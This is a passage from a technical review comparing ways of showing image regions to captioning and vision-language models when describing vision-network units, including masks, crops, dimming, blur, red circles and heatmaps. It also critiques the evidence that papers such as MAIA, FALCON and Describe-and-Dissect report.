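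This makes it hard to compare a mask with a crop or a heatmap. Suppose one display leads a captioner to "dog's ear" and another leads it to "pictures of animals", and the three annotators wrote "pointed shapes", "animals" and "brown fur". The vaguer caption could well score higher, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that its display was better. Because the annotators saw highlighted regions, their answers will also tend to favour similar displays. At a minimum, the comparison needs a constant label such as "depictions" as a baseline, and a display that cannot beat it has not been shown to help. Testing each description on new images avoids relying on the annotators.

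### MAIA's dimmed images

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) took that second route in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Their system, MAIA, is a general vision-language model (GPT-4V) that writes and runs its own experiments on a unit. It can retrieve the unit's 15 top-activating ImageNet images, use a generator to create or edit images, and measure how strongly the unit responds to each.

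MAIA also receives masked images, but its mask is applied to the pixels. A semi-opaque layer darkens everything outside the regions where activation exceeds the 95th percentile, and generated images are returned to MAIA in the same form. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can also pass the images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments and is instructed to focus on the unmasked parts. The captioner therefore receives the surroundings as dim but legible pixels, whereas MILAN's captioner receives them only through the encoder's late layers.

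The researchers scored each description by having GPT-4 write prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and for neutral pictures, then generating the pictures and recording the unit's response. For 100 units of ResNet-152, pictures that matched MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 3.50, compared with 2.99 for MILAN's. Human experts with the same tools reached 4.15 on a quarter of the units.

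They also built 85 artificial units whose meaning they knew in advance. Judges found MAIA's label closer to the truth than MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. A segmentation model that outlines concepts cleanly made the masks for these units, so the test avoids the blurred and blocky regions that real activation maps give. Some units respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Dimming has an obvious advantage over blacking out here, because the leash stays in the picture, and MAIA can then generate a dog without one.

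None of this shows the effect of the display alone. MAIA has a far stronger captioner than MILAN and can also run experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA without the real example images and then without the generated ones, but they did not vary the darkening. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor built on the same tools, which replaced GPT-4V with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and kept the tool that describes highlighted regions.

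## FALCON and Describe-and-Dissect: cropping the active region

MAIA's darkened images still contain the area around the active region. Cropping removes that area, and an ordinary captioner can describe the crop with no change to its image encoder. FALCON describes a unit from crops alone, while Describe-and-Dissect uses both crops and whole photographs.

### How FALCON gets from a crop to a word

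Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues designed FALCON (*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, 2023) mainly for a network's final layer, where each unit gives one number per image instead of a grid. To find the part of the image responsible for that number, they use Grad-CAM, which weights each channel map of a convolutional layer by how much a small change in it would change the number, then adds the maps together.

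In a ResNet, this leads back to the unit's own activation map. The final number h_i is the average of channel i over the P positions of the last block:

h_i = (1/P) Σ_p A_i(p)

No other channel affects h_i, so all the other weights are zero. If Grad-CAM uses the last block, its heatmap is A_i divided by P. Kalibhat and colleagues threshold the heatmap and crop the image to the part that remains.

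FALCON then uses CLIP to match each crop with existing captions from LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. It keeps the five closest captions for each crop and extracts their nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases. It drops words like "photo" and "background", and gives each remaining word w a score:

score(w) = (1/|T|) Σ_q max_p C(q, p, w)

T is the set of crops. C(q, p, w) is the CLIP similarity between crop q and its p-th caption if that caption contains the word w, and zero otherwise. Only words that score above 0.08 are kept.

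Suppose the invented ear unit has four crops, and every matching caption has a similarity of 0.30. If "ear" appears in the captions of three crops and "lawn" in those of only one, "ear" scores 0.90 / 4, or 0.225, while "lawn" scores 0.075 and is dropped. "Dog" would probably appear for all four crops and rank first.

Kalibhat and colleagues use contrast images to remove words like "dog". On these images, the unit's response is below average but the other units respond much as they do to the activating images. FALCON captions the contrast images too, and deletes their words from the list. For one unit of SimCLR, a network trained without labels, the first list was "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded" (a komondor is a large white dog with a coat like a mop). The contrast images contained other white dogs, so FALCON deleted "white" and "dog" and kept the other four words.

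This step shifts descriptions from general objects toward details, but it can delete a correct word. For example, if a unit responds only to coats that are both white and corded, "white" belongs in its description, but the step would remove it because white dogs with ordinary coats don't activate the unit.

### Local concepts

Crops allow FALCON to describe two units differently even when the same photograph activates both. For one picture of an aircraft, its words included "nose" for one unit and "tail" for another. For a picture of a cat, it gave "fur pattern" and "stripe" for one unit and "face" for another. Captions of the whole photograph would have been the same for both units. Kalibhat and colleagues present this ability to distinguish units as an advantage over CLIP-Dissect, which matches words to whole images.

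In *Describe-and-Dissect*, an earlier version of *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue that relying on crops largely restricts FALCON to local concepts, which occupy part of an image, and makes it miss holistic ones, which only the whole image conveys. They add that Kalibhat and colleagues noted this themselves, but the FALCON paper lists different limitations, such as the need for a vision-language model that covers the subject matter.

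A local concept can be a colour, a pattern or a whole object, as well as a part of an object. In a ResNet-50 trained with labels, FALCON's crops for early layers led to words for colours and geometric patterns. Toward the final layer, the crops grew larger and the words became more descriptive. Final-layer descriptions elsewhere in the paper include "ambulance", "garden spider" and "hubcap", and the first two are whole objects. A crop around a whole object is most likely to lose the surrounding scene.

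FALCON also leaves most units without a description. A unit qualifies only if more than ten images raise its response above a strict threshold, which Kalibhat and colleagues set at 16 standard deviations above the mean. In SimCLR's final layer, 21.9% of units qualified, compared with 0.68% (about 14 of 2,048) in the ResNet-50 trained with labels. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* therefore evaluates FALCON separately from methods that describe every unit. In the experiments for *CoSy* (2024), a comparison of description methods, FALCON worked only on layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet-18.

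For the other units, Kalibhat and colleagues describe groups that activate together. One unit responds to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater coral, and another responds to rockets and morel mushrooms. The images that strongly activate both show only morel textures. The crop for a group is the area where all its units' heatmaps overlap, so adding a unit can shrink the crop that the captioner receives but not enlarge it.

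To check FALCON's words, Kalibhat and colleagues showed raters each unit's crops beside its contrast images and asked which words fitted the crops but not the contrast images. Raters accepted 84% of the six top-ranked words per unit. In a second study, of 115 units, raters chose FALCON's words as the best description 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%.

These results are weaker evidence for cropping than they look. The raters saw the same crops as FALCON, so they could not notice a scene or an object that the crop had removed. They also had to find words that excluded the contrast images. FALCON's last step does this too, but MILAN and Network Dissection do not attempt it. In a fairer comparison, which used crops for both methods, raters preferred FALCON's retrieved captions to captions generated by the model BLIP-2 by only 58% to 42%.

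### From a map to a rectangle

To make the crops for Describe-and-Dissect, Bai and colleagues take the images that most strongly activate a unit and process each activation map separately.

They first choose a threshold by Otsu's method, a 1979 technique for separating the dark and light parts of a grey picture. A threshold λ splits the map into a foreground (the values above λ) and a background (the values below it). W_f and W_b are the fractions of the map in each group, and mean_f and mean_b are the average values. The method picks the λ that maximises

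W_b W_f (mean_b − mean_f)²

The squared difference is larger when the threshold separates high responses from low ones. The product of the two fractions is largest when the groups are the same size, so the method tends not to cut off a very small group unless its values are far above the rest.

The foreground that Otsu's method picks doesn't depend on how strongly the unit responded. Doubling every value in the map would quadruple every score but leave the same cells in the foreground. Unlike Network Dissection's threshold, Otsu's method finds a foreground in any map that isn't completely flat. This does little harm here, because Bai and colleagues crop only the images with the highest activations.

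Next, the image-processing library OpenCV traces the outline of each region above the threshold, and the program converts each outline to a bounding rectangle. A compact region fills most of its rectangle, but a thin diagonal one does not. For example, a leash 10 pixels wide that runs from corner to corner of a 100-pixel square covers about 1,400 of its 10,000 pixels, and the other 86% of the crop shows whatever lies on either side.

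The program then crops the largest rectangles from the original photograph, up to a fixed number. It selects them by size, so it takes a large region of moderate response before a small one with the highest response. To avoid near-duplicates, it skips any rectangle whose IoU with an earlier crop is at or above a limit η.

Bai and colleagues report using an IoU limit of η = 4 in all experiments. IoU never exceeds 1, so this limit excludes nothing and may be a misprint for 0.4. If the program did use 4, several almost identical crops of one spot could enter the collection, and the captioner's output would overstate how often their contents occur.

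### How the threshold can miss an ear

Suppose the map for a close-up of the invented dog is a 4 by 4 grid. The unit responds most strongly to the ear, about half as strongly to the rest of the head and hardly at all to the lawn.

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only two cuts are possible. The lower one falls between 0.1 and 0.5, and the upper one between 0.5 and 0.9.

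| Cut | Foreground | W_f | mean_f | W_b | mean_b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Ear and rest of head | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Upper | Ear only | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.233 | 0.083 |

The lower cut determines the crop, so the crop shows the whole head. The ear is visible but not marked, and a captioner would most naturally write "a dog's head" or "a close-up of a dog".

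If the response to the rest of the head were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the upper cut would score higher (0.088 against 0.083) and the crop would contain only the ear. A small difference in the response to one area can therefore switch the crop between a part and an object, even though the ear is the strongest area in both cases.

A smaller ear is harder to isolate. With one cell at 0.9, seven at 0.5 and eight at 0.1, the lower cut scores 0.051 and the upper cut 0.022. The response to the rest of the head would have to fall to about 0.36 before the method isolated the ear. Otsu's method assumes two levels of response, so it has to merge two levels when a map has three. When the strongest level also covers the fewest cells, the method usually merges it with the middle one.

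### Crops and photographs in one collection

Bai and colleagues rank the crops and the original images together by mean activation, so a crop is captioned only if the unit responds strongly to it when it fills the frame.

In the 4 by 4 example, the mean over the whole photograph is 0.4. If the responses stayed the same after cropping, a crop of the head would have a mean of 0.7 and a crop of the ear 0.9, so both would outrank the photograph. In practice the responses change, because enlarging a crop changes the size of everything in it and blurs fine detail. A unit that depends on the surroundings should respond less to the crop, which gives the whole photograph a better chance of keeping its place in the ranking. The balance between local and holistic images in the collection therefore varies by unit, although ranking by the mean favors crops.

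The captioner BLIP describes each selected image separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes ten pictures of each candidate. Bai and colleagues rank all 50 pictures by the unit's response and take each candidate's five best ranks, r_1 to r_5:

s = −(r_1² + … + r_5²) / 5

The candidate with the highest s receives 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0. Describe-and-Dissect multiplies these points by the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's pictures and the unit's top-activating images, including crops. The second-placed candidate can win only if its similarity is more than a third higher than the first's.

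This last step can reject an accidental description. If the captions mention a lawn but generated images of lawns don't excite the unit, "lawn" will rank low. The step is much less useful for choosing between "dog's ears" and "dogs", since most pictures of dogs include ears. If none of the five candidates mentions ears, the final description can't mention them.

The prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo also affects the wording. One of its two worked examples gives the answer "red-themed scenes". When Bai and colleagues used the small photographs of CIFAR-100 to describe units from the first two layers of a ResNet-50, the descriptions included "dark-themed imagery", "blue-themed oceanic scenes" and "green-themed imagery". Close-up crops probably encourage words for colour, but the "-themed" phrasing seems to come from the prompt, and some of the emphasis on colour may too.

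### Three units, three different problems

Bai and colleagues give two examples in which whole images worked better than crops. For unit 64 in layer 1, the crops conveyed only "blue", while the whole images conveyed something "aquatic". They consider "aquatic" the more nuanced description.

The description that includes "aquatic" may also be less accurate. Layer 1 is the first of ResNet-50's four groups of layers, where receptive fields are still small. The first convolution covers 7 pixels, the pooling step extends this to 11, and the group's three 3×3 convolutions add 8 each, for a square 35 pixels wide. A unit with such a small receptive field cannot recognise a seascape. It might respond to the texture of water, but then crops of water should have shown that texture. Otherwise it responds to blue, and "aquatic" came from the whole photographs because much of what is blue in photographs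 is water, which would be context bias.

The second example is more convincing. For unit 120 in layer 3, the crops covered such small areas that they left out what BLIP needed to identify the animal, and it tended to give them irrelevant captions. The "canine" theme was clearer in the set's two uncropped images. By this layer the receptive field is wider than a 224-pixel image, so the unit could respond to a whole dog, or to a small detail that it detects as part of one.

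Describe-and-Dissect failed on unit 515 in layer 3, which Bai and colleagues think probably represents animal ears. It gave a more generic description that left out the ears and wrongly added that the animals were resting. Bai and colleagues don't attribute this failure to the crops. A threshold like the one in the 4 by 4 example could have produced crops of whole heads, but "resting" suggests that the captioner received images of whole bodies, in wide crops or uncropped photographs. The summary could also have dropped the ears, because the prompt specifies a label of one to five words that covers most of the captions.

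### What the ratings compare

To test cropping alone, Bai and colleagues ran the method without the crops and compared the descriptions. They report no scores, only examples that they present as cases where cropping helped. One example, on the *Describe-and-Dissect* project page, gives the candidate descriptions for unit 475 in layer 3, where adding crops eliminated irrelevant associations. These examples show that crops can remove context bias, but not how often they do so or how often they make a description worse.

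Describe-and-Dissect does test some of its steps other than cropping. Raters judged the full method better than a version without the generated pictures in layers 2 to 4, and equally good in layer 1. On 26 units of the final layer, whose correct meanings are the names of ImageNet classes, replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo raised the CLIP similarity between descriptions and class names from 0.64 to 0.76. Changing the language model alone can evidently make a large difference, so it is harder to attribute the whole system's performance to the crops.

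The main evidence is crowd ratings of whole systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw ten top-activating images for each unit and rated four descriptions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The study covered 800 units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 units of a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of places. The table gives averages over the four layers of each network.

| Method | Uses the location of the response? | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
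|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | Yes, through crops | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | No | 3.67 | 3.52 |
| MILAN | Yes, through masks | 3.21 | 3.14 |
| Network Dissection | Yes, through masks | 3.14 | 3.33 |

Describe-and-Dissect leads by about half a point on ResNet-50 and slightly more on ResNet-18. Raters also chose its description as the best of four about half the time on ResNet-50, compared with 19% to 26% for CLIP-Dissect, depending on the layer. These results clearly favor the system as a whole.

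CLIP-Dissect came second without using location at all, ahead of MILAN and Network Dissection, which do use it. This suggests that knowing where a unit fired isn't the main reason for a good rating. Differences in vocabulary and captioner evidently outweighed the benefit of a mask, so they could also account for much of Describe-and-Dissect's lead. Bai and colleagues compared Describe-and-Dissect with FALCON, its closest rival that uses crops, only on example units.

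The choice of images shown to raters also matters. Bai and colleagues used the images with the highest mean activation, as CLIP-Dissect does, and say that images with the highest peak activation would probably have suited MILAN better. For a unit that responds to ears, ranking by the mean would favour close-ups of heads over distant dogs with one strongly activating ear, and "dog" would describe those close-ups well.

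The images shown to raters had no highlighting. Bai and colleagues write in one place that these images came from the original collection, which contains no crops, but elsewhere they justify the lack of highlighting by saying that their crops provide similar information. If the raters saw only whole photographs, they could not tell whether "dog" or "dog's ear" better described what the unit responded to. If they also saw crops, they were judging the descriptions against images made by one of the four methods being compared. Bai and colleagues advise taking the comparison "with a grain of salt", because the choice of images, the activation threshold for any highlighting and the treatment of inactive regions can all change the ratings.

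## Blurring, dimming or marking the surroundings: tests on models that match or describe image regions

When raters judge a unit's description, they are judging both whether the activation map marked the right region and whether the captioner described that region well. Other researchers have studied only the second question. They take an image region whose contents they already know, such as a dog that somebody has outlined, prepare the picture in different ways and measure how well a model identifies the region. These experiments are evidence about the model that receives the picture, not about units, and most of their regions are much cleaner than those an enlarged 7 by 7 map can provide.

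### Fifteen treatments of 1,600 photographs

The early tests used CLIP. In *Image Segmentation Using Text and Image Prompts*, Lüddecke and Ecker (2021) took 1,600 photographs from LVIS, a dataset whose pictures contain several labelled objects, and chose one object in each. CLIP compared each photograph with the names of the objects in it, and a softmax turned the similarities into probabilities across those names. They then altered the photograph to emphasise the chosen object, ran CLIP again and recorded how far that object's probability rose. For example, if CLIP gives "dog" 30% for the original photograph and 65% after everything except the dog is blacked out, the gain is 35 points.

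| Treatment | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Surroundings black | 23.40 |
| Surroundings at 10% brightness | 13.85 |
| Surroundings at 50% brightness | 3.08 |
| Surroundings blurred | 13.15 |
| Surroundings blurred and at 10% brightness | 21.73 |
| Crop | 13.60 |
| Crop with a wide margin | 6.27 |
| Crop, surroundings blurred | 15.34 |
| Crop, surroundings at 10% brightness | 21.73 |
| Crop, surroundings blurred and at 10% brightness | 23.50 |
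| Red outline around the object | 2.29 |
| Object dyed red in a greyscale picture | 1.21 |
| Summary token limited to the object's patches, last layer | 1.34 |
| Summary token limited to the object's patches, every layer | 1.71 |
| All tokens limited to the object's patches, every layer | −14.44 |

(The figure 21.73 appears for two different combinations, so one of them may be a copying error.)

Dimming the surroundings helped much more when it was severe. Reducing them to half brightness gained 3 points, reducing them to a tenth gained 14, and making them fully black gained 23. MAIA's semi-opaque layer lies somewhere on this scale, so its effect on a captioner probably depends a good deal on its opacity. Cropping with a wide margin lost more than half of the gain. Lüddecke and Ecker adopted the combination of crop, blur and dimming because it scored highest, but it beat plain black surroundings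 by only 0.1 points.

A black background scored so well partly because the competing names all belong to other objects in the same photograph, and it removes those objects. The test also doesn't cover parts of objects. It shows that CLIP picks "dog" more easily when the sofa is removed, but a researcher studying the invented ear unit wants to know whether a captioner would write "ear" or "dog".

The methods in the last three rows leave the photograph unchanged and apply the mask inside CLIP by restricting which tokens can exchange information. When only the object's patches and the summary token could interact in every layer, the object's probability fell by 14 points. Lüddecke and Ecker conclude that combining image and mask inside the model needs a more complex strategy. A likely reason for the fall is that CLIP was never trained with such restrictions, whereas it has certainly processed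 photographs with dark or plain backgrounds.

### Red circles and the size of the model

The red outline gained only 2 points, but Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) found a much larger benefit from marking in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* They used bird photographs from the CUB dataset with labelled points on the body, and CLIP had to match each point to its name. For each point, they either cropped the photograph around it or drew a thin red circle there. With circles, CLIP matched 58.2% of the names to the right point, against 25.5% with crops and 8.2% by chance.

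Cropping should work worst for object parts. A close-up of brown feathers could come from almost anywhere on a bird, while a circle drawn on the image leaves the whole bird in view, so CLIP can use its shape. FALCON's crops of aircraft still produced words for parts, presumably because the crops were large enough to include something distinctive.

Model size helps reconcile the two results. On the same matching task, the largest CLIP that Shtedritski and colleagues tried scored 58.2%, while the smaller version that Lüddecke and Ecker used scored 22.2%. Shtedritski and colleagues think CLIP learned about circles from web images that people had marked by hand. They searched six million images from a public subset of CLIP's training data and found 70 with such marks, about 0.001%. Only a large model trained on a very large collection would learn much from so few examples.

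The shape and colour of the mark also mattered. Averaged over colours and sizes, circles matched 33.5% of the points, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. Red was the best colour for a circle, at 36.4%, and yellow the worst, at 32.4%. People who mark up pictures tend to use red, although it isn't the most conspicuous choice because it is common in photographs.

Marks from the web also carry associations. Shtedritski and colleagues had CLIP sort 1,000 computer-generated faces into positive, neutral and criminal categories. The largest model put 63.9% of the faces in a criminal category when they were unmarked and 80.9% when each had a red circle. One of the five models put slightly fewer of these faces in a criminal category when they were circled. The researchers suspect that police footage and missing-person reports in the training data cause the association. A red circle could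 likewise lead to a sinister description of a unit that responds to faces.

*FALIP* (Zhuang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that marking or blurring an image can hurt ordinary recognition. When CLIP had to tell 120 breeds of dog or 200 species of bird apart, red circles lowered its accuracy slightly and blurred surroundings lowered it a lot. Zhuang and colleagues explain that the circle adds red to a picture in which colour may identify the species, and that the blur also hides some of the animal. Blur did little harm on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto unrelated landscapes to mislead classifiers, because it obscured the misleading background. A captioner makes a similar error when it names the lawn around the object a unit responds to, so blur should help most where context bias is worst.

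Zhuang and colleagues' own method leaves every pixel unchanged. It adds a matrix M to the attention scores inside CLIP:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

Here Q, K and V are the usual attention matrices and d is the length of their vectors. M is positive only where the summary token attends to the marked region's patches, and it fades toward the region's edge. Unlike Lüddecke and Ecker's method, which cut connections, this one only strengthens some of them. With it, CLIP chose correctly 51.3% of the time on RefCOCOg, a test of finding the object that a phrase refers to, against 45.7% with red circles under the same conditions.

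### Blurred surroundings, alone and with a crop

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Visual Prompting*, argued that boxes and circles are too coarse because they always include some background. They compared crops, boxes, circles, fine outlines, and greyed or blurred surroundings. Blurring everything outside an accurate outline of the object did better overall than cropping or greying. They noted that the result resembles a photograph with a shallow depth of field, which is common on the web.

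The experiment in *DisCLIP* (Bracha, Shaar and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to describing a unit, because its output is a phrase. A language model proposes candidates for the next word, and CLIP scores each one by its similarity to the target object, minus a weighted similarity to the other objects in the scene. CLIP receives the target as a crop, a photograph with blurred surroundings, or both with equal weight. A second model, the listener, then tries to find the object from the finished phrase. The table gives the listener's accuracy in per cent on two collections of photographs.

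| Picture of the target | ReCLIP listener, RefClef | ReCLIP listener, Flickr30k | mDETR listener, RefClef | mDETR listener, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and blur | 67.4 | 77.9 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| Crop only | 52.2 | 61.7 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
| Blur only | 48.8 | 63.7 | 29.4 | 32.7 |
| Crop with mirrored padding | 45.2 | 58.1 | 27.0 | 31.1 |

Combining the crop with the blurred image scored highest every time, and neither was clearly better alone. Bracha and colleagues suggest that the crop keeps CLIP focused on the target while the blurred image supplies context. CLIP also resizes its input, which stretches a long thin crop, whereas the blurred image keeps the object's proportions and position. Mirrored padding was meant to prevent the stretching but scored lowest in all four columns.

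It is less certain how much the combination helps. The combination led the next best picture by about 15 points when the listener was ReCLIP, and by 3 to 5 when it was mDETR, a separately trained detector. ReCLIP is built on CLIP, so phrases that CLIP scored highly would naturally suit it.

### Giving the model the mask separately

*Alpha-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) changes the model instead of the picture. It adds a fourth channel to the image's usual red, green and blue, set to 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and a new layer processes this channel alongside the colours. The new layer's weights start at zero, so before training the model ignores the fourth channel and behaves like CLIP. Sun and colleagues then trained the image encoder on millions of pairs of regions and captions. In a tenth of cases they instead used an ordinary captioned image with the fourth channel set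 to 1 everywhere, so that the model would keep its ability to process whole pictures.

They tested it on photographs of 919 kinds of object, with an outline of the object in each.

| Method (larger CLIP model) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP, photograph unchanged | 73.48 |
| CLIP with a red circle | 73.37 |
| CLIP retrained on regions with a plain background | 63.50 |
| Alpha-CLIP, whole image marked | 73.37 |
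| Alpha-CLIP, box around the object | 75.62 |
| Alpha-CLIP, exact mask | 77.41 |

A plain background lowered the score by 10 points here, although black surroundings had produced a large gain for Lüddecke and Ecker. Lüddecke and Ecker's photographs contained several objects, and the rest of the scene led to wrong answers. In a photograph with one main subject, the background more often helps identify it. The retraining may also have lowered the score, as Sun and colleagues think. Whether to remove the background when describing a unit probably depends on whether its top-activating images are crowded.

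A box gave slightly more than half of the gain from an exact mask, which is mildly encouraging for activation maps, since they are rarely exact. But a box contains the whole object, while a thresholded map may cut off part of it.

Later multimodal models also accept the mask as a separate input. The survey *From Structure to Synergy* (2026) lists Osprey and FineCaption as examples, along with RegionGPT, which pools image features inside the mask much as MILAN does. *One Patch to Caption Them All* (Bianchi, Pacini and colleagues, 2025) averages the vectors of the patches in a region and trains a decoder to turn the average into a caption. Unlike MILAN's sum, the average doesn't give extra weight to large regions. The method works best with DINO-family image encoders, whose individual patches carry more local meaning than CLIP's.

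These models work without hiding or painting over any pixels, but each needs an encoder or decoder built for regions. The strongest captioners are general models that accept only ordinary pictures, so how the region is shown in the picture still matters for them.

### What multimodal models do with the same displays

In *RESAnything*, Wang and Zhang (2025) compared five ways of displaying an image region to Pixtral 12B, a general vision-language model. Their system finds the part of a photograph that a phrase such as "guy on right" refers to. A segmentation model cuts the photograph into candidate regions, Pixtral writes a sentence about each one, and the system picks the region whose sentence best fits the phrase. If the display leads Pixtral to a poor description, the system tends to choose the wrong region. The score is the average IoU between the chosen and correct regions, on phrases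 about people.

| Display given to the model | Average IoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Mask-crop (crop with black outside the region) | 47.2 |
| Blurred surroundings | 43.5 |
| Original image and contour | 48.4 |
| Box and contour | 50.4 |
| Original image and mask-crop | 56.2 |
| Blurred surroundings and mask-crop | 67.4 |
| Contour and mask-crop | 68.5 |
| Box and mask-crop | 72.2 |

Wang and Zhang call the mask-crop the worst display, but blur alone did worse in their own figures. In their examples, Pixtral got the region's location and the person's action wrong when it saw only the mask-crop. With blur alone, it had trouble telling where the sharp area ended, and the blur could hide details that showed what the person was doing. Adding the original photograph to the mask-crop restored the context, but nothing in the photograph marked the region, so other things in the scene distracted the model.

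The pairs that did well all contain one close view of the region and one wide view that marks its place. DisCLIP's combination of crop and blur has the same structure. Describe-and-Dissect's mixture of crops and photographs is loosely similar, but nothing marks the region in the photographs.

The gaps probably won't be the same size for units. Phrases like "guy on right" depend on position and action, which a mask-crop removes, while a unit for ears usually fires wherever the ear is. Pixtral also uses the displays in a later step, when it checks the picture against a description of the target, so the scores do not measure the written descriptions alone.

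### Colour that leaks into the description

Wang and Zhang's finding about colour applies more directly. When they drew a region's contour as a coloured overlay on the photograph, the colour could change the attributes Pixtral reported for the region. When they used both a box and a contour, both colours affected the descriptions, even if they instructed the model to concentrate on one of them. Contours without the colour overlay avoided this but were often confusing, especially when the region had an intricate shape. Wang and Zhang settled on a mask-crop to show the region's colours and a box to show its location.

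These tests did not include heatmaps. A heatmap's colours should leak into the description more, since they cover the inside of the region. Adding a second, uncoloured picture of the same region, as in *RESAnything*, would work here too. Ferrando and colleagues compared masks with heatmaps directly on SAE features.

Colour still affects newer models in other settings. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) measured how colouring some of the words in short sentences changes the sentiment scores that vision-language models give them. Compared with black text, green or blue positive words raised the score by up to 0.42, and red negative words lowered it by up to 0.48. Because the study tested printed words, it shows only that colour can affect these models' output.

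The best mark also depends on the model. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine vision-language models with 16 marker styles, varying in size, shape, colour and label position, and found that no style was best for every model. The models had to say which of two marked points was closer to the camera, or which point in one picture corresponded to a point in another. Changing only the marker moved a model's accuracy by as much as 21%. On the depth task, size and label position generally mattered more than colour or shape, but some models' accuracy changed a lot when red markers became blue. Llama 4 Scout was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers but less accurate with blue ones.

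These tasks had one right answer, and free descriptions may be more or less sensitive to how a region is displayed. Still, a researcher who finds that contours work well with one captioner cannot assume they will work well with another, and two published systems that differ in both display and captioner are hard to compare.

An imperfect mark is usually better than no mark. *Cross-modal Context-aware Learning for Visual Prompt Guided Multimodal Image Understanding* (2025) describes a system that captions aerial and satellite images, using a box to mark the region of interest. Without the box, the system gave generic descriptions of the whole scene, sometimes including irrelevant background and omitting the target. Changing the size of the language model had a much smaller effect than removing the box.

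### A display built for units: Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, combine several of these treatments for real units. They trace groups of connected units through the layers of an image classifier and show four images for each unit, chosen from its ten top-activating ones. Their program prepares each image in six steps:

1. It enlarges the activation map to the size of the image.
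2. It smooths the enlarged map with a Gaussian blur, to suppress noise.
3. It thresholds the smoothed map to get a mask.
4. It finds the largest connected region and draws a rectangle around it.
5. It crops the image to that rectangle and brings the crops to a standard format.
6. It darkens the less active areas that remain inside the crop.

The second step blurs the map, not the photograph, so the viewer receives a sharp crop with darkened corners, much like the combination of cropping and dimming that gained about 22 points for Lüddecke and Ecker. A plain rectangle, like Describe-and-Dissect's, includes extra surroundings around a thin diagonal region, and darkening also makes these less prominent.

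Smoothing favours broad responses over narrow ones. In the earlier example, a single active cell of value 8 is enlarged into a hill 64 pixels wide. If the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 16 pixels (an assumed value), the hill's peak falls to about 3, while the middle of a large area with the same response stays at 8. If both are in the same map, a threshold at half of the maximum would then delete the single cell. Keeping only the largest region has a similar effect, because it keeps a large area of moderate response instead of a small area of strong response. It also means that if a dog's two ears form separate regions, the crop shows only one of them.

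Kwon and colleagues wrote the text labels in their figures by hand, and their pipeline has no captioner. Of the 33 people they surveyed, 70% agreed that their circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than those of an earlier method. The comparison covered whole circuits, so it didn't measure the effects of the smoothing, the crop or the darkening separately.

### What each treatment preserves

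| Treatment | What the model still receives | What it loses or acquires |
|---|---|---|
| Black surroundings | The region's own colours and texture, and its outline | Neighbouring objects, and with them the action and the setting |
| Crop | The region enlarged | Position and size in the scene, and true proportions if the crop is stretched |
| Dimmed surroundings | Position, and neighbours that are faint or clear depending on the brightness | At half brightness, neighbours compete almost as before |
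| Blurred surroundings | Position, size and the rough layout of the scene | A clear boundary, and fine detail near it |
| Circle, box or contour | Nearly the whole photograph | The mark's colour and associations, with an effect that varies between models |
| Mask as a separate input | The whole photograph, unaltered | Nothing from the picture, but the model needs special training |

Blurring the surroundings has the longest record of tests on known objects, but it has hardly been tested on units. MILAN, FALCON, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA all use other treatments, and Lanza and colleagues blurred surroundings only to score finished descriptions. They had trouble with black masks in scoring, which is consistent with the 10-point loss on plain backgrounds in Alpha-CLIP's comparison. None of this work tests whether a captioner would also describe units better from images with blurred surroundings.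 Wang and Zhang reported scores of 43.5 for blur alone and 67.4 for blur with a mask-crop, so it may be worth testing the two together.

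## Masks against heatmaps on the same features: the 2026 steering study

Ferrando and colleagues tested how masks and heatmaps affect descriptions of actual units, which cannot be learned from tests on known regions. They gave one captioner the same five images of each SAE feature in both forms and scored the resulting descriptions in the same way. They were mainly interested in a different method, which adds a feature to the model's representation of a blank image, but their comparison of masks and heatmaps covers thousands of features.

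### The same five images in two forms

The features come from the image encoders of two vision-language models, Google's Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. Google kept Gemma 3's encoder frozen while it trained the language model, whereas InternVL3's encoder and language model trained together. Ferrando and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer of each encoder and another on a layer three quarters of the way through Gemma 3's encoder. Each model captioned the features from its own encoder, with the 27-billion-parameter version used for Gemma 3.

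For each feature, they selected the five images with the highest mean activation. The masked version hid every patch where the feature was inactive, while the heatmap version showed the whole photograph under a green overlay that varied with the feature's activation. If the invented dog's ear fills 4% of a photograph, a mask would leave about 164 of Gemma 3's 4,096 patches visible, but only about ten of InternVL3's 256.

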